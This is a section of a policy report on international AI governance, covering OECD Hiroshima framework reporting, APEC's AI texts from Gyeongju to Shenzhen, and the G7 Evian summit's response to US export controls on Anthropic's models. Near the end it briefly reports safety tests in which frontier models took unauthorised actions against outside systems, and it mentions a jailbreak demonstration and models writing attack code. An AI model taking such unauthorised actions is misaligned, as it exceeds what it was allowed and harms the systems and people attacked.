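| Reported only in the first cycle (9) | ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |

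Sixteen out of 25 is a respectable rate for a voluntary scheme with no penalty for leaving, especially since companies could have used the change of questionnaire as an excuse to stop. The OECD invites annual updates, but 14 of the 16 took longer than a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's second reports appeared nearly 18 months after their first. A company missing from the second cycle hasn't necessarily left. Amazon first reported at the end of October 2025, so its update was only a month late, whereas SoftBank and Preferred Networks had published nothing since April 2025.

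Pledges were a poor guide to which companies would report in the second round. When the framework opened in February 2025, thirteen companies had promised to report, according to IT Edge News' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI code*. All of them did, though Amazon missed the first deadline by six months. At the launch of version 2.0, the list of pledges had 56 organisations, if its one blank entry is Google. By the end of November 2026, 21 of these had reported and 35 had not. The 35 included Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, the French model developer Mistral AI, Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando. They can still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but they missed the 1 September cut-off for its next review. Fourteen organisations that were not on the list, including Anthropic and NTT, also reported.

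Several important developers have never reported under the framework. Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force that helped to write the first questionnaire, but neither has answered it. xAI has not reported either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and IBM are also missing from the OECD's table, although all three are among the 13 providers of general-purpose models reviewed by Partnership on AI, a non-profit (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

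Chinese companies may not have had the choice to report. In the first cycle an organisation could report only if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adhered to the OECD principles, and China met none of these conditions. Their absence is therefore not evidence of whether they were willing to take part. But without them the framework cannot ease an American company's worry about what its Chinese competitors are doing, which is one of the main reasons a developer might hesitate to restrain itself.

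### More reports, and about what

Of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in the second cycle, ten are French. The first cycle had no French participants, and France, as host of the G7, evidently encouraged its companies to take part. The ten include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and Jus Mundi, a legal research firm. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy has reported, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy pushed for the framework during its presidency. Reports have come from 11 countries in all, far fewer than the Friends Group has members.

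Total reports rose by 40 percent between the first cycle in 2025 and the second in 2026, but reports from leading model developers fell from six to five. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 reported in the first cycle. Amazon and AI21 did not report in the second, while Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined.

The framework's defenders would reply that this is the wrong thing to count. In OECD (2025), Jerry Sheehan, the organisation's director for science, technology and innovation, argued that common reference points spread good practice, reduce the differences between national rules and encourage the use of AI, including by smaller firms. The way a hospital or bank uses a model can also harm people, however carefully the developer tested the model, and a business choosing a supplier may want to know how that supplier manages risk. The OECD argues in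 its summary of the first cycle that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception". As with any common standard, the format also becomes more useful to its users as more firms learn it.

That reply is convincing for its stated purposes. Agreeing on a shared form for describing how organisations manage AI is a coordination problem, and in three years the G7 and the OECD have produced a form, revised it and persuaded 44 organisations to use it. The reply is less convincing for frontier AI. Nobody can tell from a transport operator's report on its use of AI whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, and a norm of transparency among deployers puts little pressure on Meta or xAI, which have stayed away without visible consequences. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts or funding, which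 would give absent developers a reason to take part.

The framework does best on two tests of durability, responsibility and naming. The OECD has staff who run it, and each report carries its author's name, which the OECD principles did not achieve. The G7's political support is less certain because the leaders' June 2026 texts did not mention the process. Taking part requires little sacrifice from companies, since the form takes an afternoon and they decide how much to disclose in it.

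The new questions offer the best chance of learning more about frontier models. The OECD's next review could list which developers have defined a threshold for unreasonable risk and which let government institutes take part in their testing. To do this, it would have to name the companies and compare their answers, which is close to what participants objected to in 2025.

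## APEC's AI initiative, from Gyeongju to Shenzhen

China is not in the G7 or the OECD, but it takes part in APEC, whose leaders have adopted texts that bear on AI two years in a row. On 1 November 2025, in Gyeongju, South Korea, they adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a plan for 2026 to 2030. They addressed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, with China as chair.

### Twelve actions

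In APEC (2025), the leaders grouped twelve actions under three goals. Four concern what they call AI transformation. Under these, members review how ready they are for AI, exchange policies, work with companies and researchers, and keep improving the security and reliability of AI. Five concern capacity, meaning the skills of civil servants, companies, workers and consumers, and help for members with fewer of these skills. The other three concern infrastructure, such as data centres, power sources and electricity grids, and how to attract private money to build it.

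The initiative's language is mild, and seven of its twelve actions use the word "encourage." The readiness reviews, policy exchange and private investment are all voluntary. The firmest wording is on digital infrastructure, where members should "take appropriate measures" to keep up with the demand for data.

The leaders also acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies" and, in the closing paragraph, promised to respect flexible ways of carrying out the plan. A government can therefore license AI models, ban some, or leave them all unregulated and still comply fully.

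The initiative does not mention frontier AI or use the words "risk" or "misuse", and it sets no tests for models or duties for their developers. It refers to security, reliability and trustworthiness but never uses the word "safety". The OECD principles are also non-binding, but one of them is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. The initiative's only reference to responsibility is that members should promote public awareness of "responsible use of AI" so that consumers have more confidence in AI.

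The initiative is a plan for adopting AI, and the leaders wrote that it complements the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations". As a development programme, it can reasonably focus on adoption rather than safety. We can therefore infer very little from the United States and China both signing it about whether they could agree on how to handle dangerous models.

### Reviews, and a centre that Korea pays for

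Two APEC working groups oversee the initiative. The Digital Economy Steering Group deals with digital trade and data, and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group deals with networks. They review progress at a joint meeting every year and will hold a final review in 2030. The steering group includes the results in its annual report to senior officials, which mainly covers an older APEC roadmap for the digital economy. APEC (2026) lists the steering group under its Committee on Trade and Investment, so the AI plan is part of the organisation's trade work.

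The reviews are supposed to gather information about what members and APEC groups are doing. The leaders set no targets, so the reviewers in 2030 will have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

The most tangible promise came from the host, Korea, which decided to establish an Asia-Pacific AI Center to promote training and innovation and to help members share information. The leaders "acknowledge" this decision and specify that Korea will fund the centre itself and operate it independently. Other members therefore have no obligations to the centre and have not given it an APEC mandate, and Korea can set its programme without the approval of the twenty other members. However, the centre depends on Korean budgets and on the continued interest of later Korean governments. None of the main APEC texts on AI and digital technology from 2026 mentions it.

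The same sentence acknowledges similar efforts by other economies. China, for example, is building an international centre for cooperation on AI applications, according to the Chinese state television report *聚焦创新、治理、普惠 《关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (母, 2026).

### Chengdu, July 2026

China presented its plans as host in December 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-foreign minister, called on members to work together on frontier technologies (a broader term than frontier AI), make their standards interoperable and share the benefits fairly, according to Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen*. APEC's trade ministers took up AI briefly in May 2026. According to a Japanese government summary, METI's *2026年APEC貿易担当大臣会合 MRT声明（概要）* (2026), they promised efforts on accessibility, reliability, and either safety or security (the Japanese word can mean both). They also wanted to promote cross-border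 data transfers.

The ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy met in Chengdu on 23 July. Most of their statement, APEC (2026), is about affordable internet access, small firms and skills, but it went further than the 2025 initiative by acknowledging risks that include "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". The ministers had online scams in mind. In the next sentence they expressed "deep concern" about these scams, which cost people their savings and weaken trust in the digital economy. To deal with these risks, they called on members to support innovation and to exchange information and good practices.

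China hosted a High-Level Forum on AI in the same city the next day. Ministers, senior officials, business leaders and researchers attended, according to APEC (2026). The forum issued APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which covers secure development, responsible adoption, conditions for innovation and broad cooperation. The statement's most direct sentence on regulation encourages members "to consider policies that address risks and promote responsible AI adoption", which a government can do without adopting any.

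One sentence, nearly identical in both July texts, does bear on frontier AI. It encourages members to support open-source models, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers cannot recall these models once people have copied them, so safeguards have to be in place before release. Both texts favour open-source projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment", but neither specifies what assurance would be strong enough or who would judge it. Open source is also part of what China offers other countries, as 母 reported. The texts' conditions on security, data protection and intellectual property look like concessions made to reach agreement, though the texts do not show which members asked for them.

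The forum used firmer language on data. Its participants wrote that they "will work to facilitate" data flows across borders, which they called critical to AI development, while elsewhere they still usually wrote "encourage".

Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads the APEC Secretariat, told the forum that members can learn from one another because they are at different stages of AI development. APEC quoted him calling the initiative "a practical framework" for sharing expertise. 母 reported that he also said APEC does not intend to impose a standard system on any member and only wants their systems to work together.

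### Shenzhen, November 2026

Senior officials preparing the leaders' meeting called for stronger cooperation on AI in Dalian in August, according to China Daily's *Dalian meeting further boosts APEC cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported that, four days before the summit, China still wanted a Shenzhen declaration with practical results on trade, connectivity, the digital economy and AI.

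On 19 November the leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, APEC (2026), and a separate statement on how new technology can support jobs, APEC (2026). APEC's website also has a page for a 2026 Leaders' Declaration, which is probably the Outlook under another name, because the points that Sputnik's *APEC Countries Intend to Promote Growth, Prosperity of Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) attributed to "the declaration" closely match the Outlook. Vedomosti's *Что содержится в декларации по итогам саммита АТЭС* (2026) counted three documents besides the declaration, which fits the three that the Outlook welcomes or endorses: the jobs statement, a framework on digital trade and a blueprint on connectivity. AI, which had its own leaders' document in 2025, is not in any of the 2026 titles.

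The text of the Outlook also barely mentions AI. In the second paragraph of the Gyeongju Declaration, APEC (2025), the leaders named AI as an example of technologies whose rapid advance has profound long-term implications. In the second paragraph of the Outlook, they wrote only that "technological breakthroughs" contribute to growth. The table compares the initiative with the two main texts of 2026.

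| | AI Initiative, November 2025 | Chengdu ministers, July 2026 | Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | AI | Digital technologies and AI | Digital and emerging technologies |
| Differences between members | Different approaches to AI policy | Different approaches to digital and AI policy | No such clause on technology; all APEC cooperation is voluntary and non-binding |
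| Deliberate misuse | Absent | Of AI and other emerging technologies | Of digital and emerging technologies |
| Data flows | Absent | Continued cooperation | Continued cooperation across borders, with data protection and privacy |
| Open-source models | Absent | Encouraged, with security assurance | Absent |
| Intellectual property in AI or digital technology | Absent | A condition on support for open source | Its importance recognised |
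| Testing of frontier models | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The jobs statement shows most clearly how the term changed, because its drafters reused phrases from the 2025 initiative. "Foundational AI knowledge" became "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". In 2025 workers needed support in "the AI transition", and in 2026 they needed it in a transition of "digital and emerging technologies". The new phrases read as if someone had replaced one term throughout the earlier sentences. The jobs statement mentions AI only in the title of the 2025 initiative.

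The Chinese version of the Outlook, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), differs from the English on this point. Where the English refers to deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", the Chinese refers to deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies, as the ministers did in July. An earlier draft probably named AI, a member objected, and the change never reached the Chinese text, though neither version identifies an objector. A translator at Xinhua, the state news agency that published the Chinese version, may also have found the vaguer phrase unclear. A broader term makes sense in a statement about jobs, since robots and online platforms also change work, but that does not explain its use in the sentence on misuse, where it leaves readers unsure what the leaders are worried about.

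As host, China could choose the theme, convene a forum on AI and get a statement out of it in July, but it could not get the leaders to mention AI in their own sentences in November.

### Why adoption, skills and data

An APEC text can include a sentence only if all 21 members accept it, so the wording on each point tends to be what the most reluctant member will accept. Members can trade, tolerating one line to keep another, but any government can block a sentence it finds truly harmful. At the safety summits, by contrast, the host can publish a text that some guests refuse to sign, without removing the passages they object to.

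The 2025 talks showed this on subjects other than AI. Officials finished the Gyeongju Declaration at the last minute, and unlike the 2024 text, it does not mention "free trade" or the World Trade Organization, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific*. Canada, Australia and New Zealand condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in a separate statement, which the United States did not endorse.

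Skills and adoption make it through negotiations because they are easier problems than either of those in the first section's tables. Suppose that training civil servants to use AI is worth 3 to a country whatever its neighbours do. The country will train them with or without an agreement, it loses nothing if its neighbours do the same, and there is no cheating to detect. Governments can agree on this in any forum, but the agreement changes little. APEC can speed up the training, since a country that copies a programme that worked elsewhere avoids some mistakes.

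Data flows are closer to a coordination problem, because a firm can move data between two countries only if both allow it. But the texts do not specify the difficult details, such as which kinds of data they cover or which restrictions any government would lift. The Outlook also puts data protection and privacy in the same sentence as the free flow of data, so each government can read that sentence as support for its present rules.

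Many members also have more immediate worries than frontier models. 母 reported that some APEC economies still lack good networks, computing power and trained people. Promising not to build a dangerous model would be an odd priority for a country that could not build one. These economies' telecommunications ministers would rather discuss networks and training. APEC's AI agenda suits them, and a text devoted to extreme risks would have concerned only a few of the governments present.

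### A separate organisation

Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in his closing remarks in Gyeongju, according to Business Recorder (2025). The same report described China's efforts to present itself as the steadier advocate of open trade. Donald Trump had left Korea before the summit began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States in the leaders' group photograph (Reuters, *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits*, 2025).

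APEC did not take up the proposal. The initiative its leaders adopted at the same meeting refers to specialised international organisations without naming any. A year later, China held the chair and could have mentioned its proposed organisation, but it does not appear in either of the July statements, the Outlook or the jobs statement.

It did much better elsewhere, with 29 signatures recorded by Tanner and colleagues by the summer of 2026. States that want a new organisation can found one without the others, whereas a single objection can keep a sentence out of an APEC text. The sequence partly fits Jupille, Mattli and Snidal's argument that states create a new body when the existing ones are inadequate, though China hardly waited to find out whether APEC could be changed.

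Going around the objectors leaves them outside the new organisation. If the United States stays out, the organisation can still train officials, spread Chinese models and standards, and give developing countries a larger say than they have in the OECD. But it cannot settle the restraint problem between the two countries with the most advanced AI, because one of them would not be a member.

### Two readings of the same texts

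母 reported that experts at the Chengdu forum defended APEC's reliance on consensus and voluntary action. They argued that it lets members with different policies find particular areas in which to cooperate and gradually build understanding and trust. They thought this approach suited a technology that is still changing fast. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, expected the July statement to have a very large influence because some economies had reported that it closely matched their domestic goals.

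Lu's reason is also a reason for doubt, since governments can comply with a statement that matches their plans without changing anything. The argument about trust is better. If it is right, later texts should take up harder subjects than earlier ones did, which outsiders can check.

After one year the evidence is mixed. The initiative of November 2025 did not mention deliberate misuse, but the ministers' text of July 2026 did, and so did the leaders' text that November. By then, however, the English version of the leaders' sentence on misuse no longer named AI, and the references to open-source models were gone. The Chengdu forum committed members to hold policy dialogues on AI in the steering group's meetings, "while remaining open to new developments as AI evolves". If officials ever want to discuss dangerous capabilities within APEC, they can use that clause.

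The opposite reading is that the need for consensus removes whatever matters most for frontier risk, and this describes the texts accurately. Nothing in them would slow the release of a dangerous model. The one harm that ministers discussed at any length was fraud, which every government opposes, so rivals had no reason to disagree about it. It was reasonable to discuss, since scams do far more damage to ordinary people in the region today than AI-designed weapons do.

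However, the need for consensus among rivals is not a sufficient explanation. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to cybersecurity and biotechnology, so they have been able to agree to such language before. The change of administration in Washington since then may account for part of the difference, and the setting probably accounts for another part. The Bletchley meeting was held to discuss frontier risk, so the governments that attended had already accepted the subject. In APEC, frontier risk competes for attention with subjects such as customs procedures and fisheries, and the officials who know most about it are usually not in the meetings.

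Leaders can also discuss dangerous matters at an APEC summit without using its texts. On the day the Outlook came out, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met separately in Shenzhen, and Vedomosti reported that their countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. APEC gave them a reason to be in the same city. The charitable reading may therefore be right about the meetings, but not about the documents. APEC's 2019 leaflet claimed that the absence of legal commitments makes hard topics easier to raise, but its published texts on frontier AI do not yet support this.

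### What has lasted so far

The initiative has survived its first change of host, as expected for a five-year plan. The ministers in Chengdu said they were guided by it, and the leaders mentioned it again in Shenzhen. But its status slipped a little. In Gyeongju the leaders promised to "work towards" its goals, whereas in Shenzhen they commended it as one of APEC's efforts "to advance discussions" on new technology. Viet Nam hosts in 2027 and will have its own priorities.

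Responsibility is clear on paper. The two working groups have a yearly date and a final deadline, which is more than most summit declarations provide. But the leaders gave them no budget, and the only institution with dedicated money is the Korean centre, which does not answer to APEC. The jobs statement makes the Human Resources Development Working Group responsible and puts the results in a different annual report, so officials in two parts of APEC will now be following AI skills. Labour officials probably know more about training than trade officials do, but neither group will see all of the work.

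APEC members are supposed to share information about their activities with one another, but nothing in the initiative obliges them to publish it. A member could therefore ignore the initiative until 2030 without visibly breaking its terms. The Chengdu ministers praised the "significant achievements" of the two working groups but did not mention any findings from a progress review. Companies do not report at all, whereas anyone can read the reports from OpenAI and Google under the Hiroshima framework.

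Korea is paying for its centre, and China promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, though it announced them at its own conference in Shanghai rather than through APEC. Both offers help the people who receive the training and give the donor some influence, but neither required Korea or China to give up anything in the competition over AI.

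## The G7 summit at Evian and access to frontier models

Every other G7 member is an ally of the United States, so frontier AI ought to be an easier subject for the G7 than for APEC. The leaders addressed it at their summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15–17 June 2026, in a statement on the economy and over lunch with the heads of leading AI companies. By then, however, the American government had shown that it could cut its allies off from the best American models without warning, and much of the talk about AI concerned how to restore their access.

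### What Mythos meant for banks

Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A bank can use such a model to find and repair weak points in its systems, but a criminal can use it to find them first. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that frontier models can discover critical vulnerabilities on their own, write working attack code and carry out multi-step operations. Attackers therefore need less expertise, time and money. Defenders also benefit from faster detection and repair.

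Financial officials took notice of the new models before the G7 leaders did. In April 2026 British financial authorities, firms and the National Cyber Security Centre discussed the models, and the chairs of their group said the industry was prepared, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury also advised firms to strengthen their governance and handling of vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*.

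The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris in May, joined by the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) (G7, 2026). The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for cross-border risks. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told journalists on 19 May that the ministers had agreed to strengthen information sharing because of models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). The finance track was therefore already working on the problem a month before the leaders asked it to.

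### What the order of 12 June was

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and disclaims any power to license models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. DW reported that Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations. On 12 June Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

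Accounts of the US government's action differ. Kirton (2026) wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that Trump had signed an executive order banning access for anyone connected to other G7 members. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals.

On 16 June, Bloomberg published the text of the order, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the passage reproduced by Newstimes (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any "foreign person". So the order was a licensing requirement on a single company. Kirton appears to have confused it with Trump's executive order, which was a separate document.

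| Date in June 2026 | Document | What it did | Effect on allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | Set up voluntary early access for the government to new models | None directly |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter to Anthropic | Required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Lost both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick's second letter | Freed a list of organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | Still shut out, apart from foreign staff of the listed organisations |
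| 30 June | Lutnick's announcement | Withdrew the controls | Access began returning on 1 July |

Export officials use this kind of document, called an "is informed" letter, to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. "Foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the letter applied even to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and disabled the models worldwide.

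The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

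Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut them off.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the requirement to Canadians and Germans too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, since the user never receives the model. The department had long taken the position in published opinions that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI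 Models* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model, so allies can hardly treat the episode as closed.

### What the leaders asked for

The leaders' main text on frontier AI is one paragraph in G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which is mostly about energy, supply chains and trade imbalances. They made three requests, citing the "rapid advancement" of frontier models:

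- Finance ministers and central bank governors should further discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They should also consider productivity and jobs.
- The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector, should share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate".
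- Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups should talk to one another more.

None of these requests concerns who may use a model or when a developer may release one. The leaders did call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that call appears in a passage on energy and commodities in the full G7 text. They discussed access to AI separately and did not agree on a joint declaration about it, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

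The phrase "impartial evaluations" comes from a separate G7 statement on protecting children and teenagers online, which "The World and Japan" Database (2026) dates to 17 June. The full sentence, published by the G7, shows that the evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) presents them as part of the leaders' cooperation on frontier AI, stating that the leaders had unanimously agreed to data sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models.

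The pledge therefore covers questions such as whether a chatbot harms a fourteen-year-old, but not whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. It is also weaker than Bitter's summary suggests, since the leaders wrote only that policymaking "benefits from" such evaluations and that they would support the research. They did ask ministers to assess progress in the work on children by the end of 2026, but set no deadline for their requests on frontier AI.

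### Lunch with the chief executives

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei joined the leaders on 17 June, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Bitter adds that the heads of AI companies from every other G7 country and one from India also came, and reads the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

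Kirton, of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, counted the Evian session as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a summit. The first was at Deauville in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy brought in internet executives. France hosted both, which shows how much a presidency can do by controlling the agenda. The G7's official business channel, the Business 7, makes recommendations on many subjects, whereas the guests at Evian came only to discuss AI.

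Anthropic said publicly that it wanted its models back and that any government power to block a release should rest on a law with clear and fair procedures. Less is known about what the other companies wanted. Writing the day before, Kirton expected the executives to tell Trump that American cybersecurity depended on help from allies and that companies did not want to meet eight different sets of national rules. This was his interpretation of their interests, but it is plausible, since a common set of rules would solve a coordination problem for the companies.

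France formally set the agenda, but a letter sent from Washington five days before the summit determined its main subject. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) reports that Western allies had realised that they too could lose access to American technology at a moment's notice.

### Trusted partners

The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the American restrictions. Approved countries or companies could use the restricted models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that America had its own reasons to agree because the American and European financial systems are interconnected. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that the models could be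 dangerous, but called its reaction in some regards "strictly nationalist".

Lutnick, who had signed the letter, was at Evian with Trump, so the allies could speak to him directly. Nine days after the summit, he used their phrase in a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). According to Mayer Brown, these partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The phrase had already appeared in the American executive order of 2 June, under which developers and officials are to choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models. Neither the second letter nor the order created a scheme for allied governments.

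Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department probably did more to end the controls than the summit did. In the second letter, Lutnick credited the company's "significant progress" and its promise to work with the government on standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In his announcement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Neither passage mentions the allies' complaints, though they may have sped up the decision. Users began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

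This removed the immediate need for a scheme but gave allies no assurance about the next time. In mid-July Bitter still described the trusted partner programme as a reported initiative. The American administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but declined to release it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A European bank that builds its defences around an American model cannot tell whether it would keep access to that model in another scare.

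Neither table in the first section quite fits this bargain, because only one side can break it. The United States holds the models and loses little by withholding them for a few weeks. The allies' main response is to build their own models, which is slow and expensive. Bitter cites programmes such as the EU's InvestAI as steps towards this. InvestAI dates from 2025, so the June order did not cause it, but the order must have made the spending easier to defend.

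### What followed by December

The finance ministers have done the most. They met in Bangkok in mid-October, and Katayama announced joint exercises to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven attacks (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). In these tabletop exercises, officials talk through an imagined crisis and decide who would do what. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, compared the scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

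The French presidency was more cautious. Radiocor's *G7*, an Italian news agency report, quotes it as saying that the ministers had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to prepare together, which Radiocor took as only partial confirmation of the exercises. The quoted sentence does not mention productivity or jobs, which the leaders had asked the ministers to consider. Officials had not set a date for the exercises when EconoTimes published *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) on 17 October.

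The Cyber Expert Group had produced less, at least at first. At the end of July, Bank of Canada (2026) listed the group's recent publications, which included a 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity but nothing specifically on frontier models. The group had already run a cross-border exercise that year, so it is well placed to organise the new ones requested at Evian, and the G7 might have held something similar without that request.

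The digital ministers, who are also responsible for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. France, as chair, issued a statement on frontier AI security and raised the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A chair's statement does not bind the other ministers. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so whether the group goes ahead will depend largely on Washington.

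### What a compliance score measures

Kirton calls the G7 "a proven performer" in governing AI and bases this on the compliance scores of the G7 Research Group. The group's analysts choose a sample of commitments from each summit and grade every member on each one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The analysts then average the grades and convert the result to a percentage:

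score = 50 × (average grade + 1).

A member that only partly keeps every promise therefore scores 50 percent, not zero.

Kirton puts the G7's overall compliance with its commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74 percent, and that of the United States at 76 percent. For the 2025 commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology, the average was 91 percent and the American score 84 percent. A score of 74 percent corresponds to an average grade of +0.48, which members would get if they fully kept 48 percent of their commitments and partly kept the rest, or if they fully kept 74 percent and broke the rest. The percentage alone does not distinguish between these very different records.

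Soft wording is a bigger problem. The leaders at Evian asked finance ministers to "further discuss" AI, and the Bangkok meeting alone would probably be enough for full marks. The joint exercises would be far more useful, but they could not raise the grade any higher. The words "as appropriate" likewise make it hard to fail the Cyber Expert Group for sharing too little. And since no sentence promised allies access to American models, the United States could repeat the order of 12 June without lowering its grade. Kirton published the 84 percent figure four days after that order, but had no reason to reduce it, since the grades measure only whether members acted on particular sentences.

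The scores are good for narrower purposes. They help identify promises that governments have forgotten and members that did less than the others on the same text, as the United States did on the 2025 commitments. But members can raise their average either by keeping harder promises or by writing easier ones, so a reader has to look at the promises to know which happened.

### Finance as a way in

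Cyberattacks on banks are a security problem, but finance ministries have some advantages in handling them. Banks in different countries lend to one another and often rely on the same technology suppliers, so an attack on one can hurt the rest. Every government therefore gains if the others are prepared, which makes joint exercises close to a coordination problem. Financial supervisors can also give orders to the firms at risk. Colliander reported, for example, that Sweden's regulator has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves.

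Sharing information is harder than running exercises. A bank that admits a breach may lose customers, and a government that learns of a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it for its own spies. Supervisors can address the first problem by requiring banks to report breaches confidentially, but they have no say over whether a government discloses a flaw.

The approach also reaches only the likely victims of attacks. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI. He called on authorities to support safe and responsible release of models (FSB, 2026) and on financial institutions to improve their ability to recover from attacks. Finance ministries can act on the advice to banks, but they do not supervise AI developers. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department made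 the decision, and the Treasury is not among the departments that review export licences. The US Treasury secretary, who sits with the G7's finance ministers, therefore had no formal part in the one decision that kept a frontier model out of their countries.

A financial focus also gives officials only a partial picture of the risk. Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. His warning followed tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorised actions against outside systems (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). A central bank has good reason to worry about such a model attacking a payment network, but much less reason, or expertise, to examine why the model acted that way or whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

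### What China's absence costs

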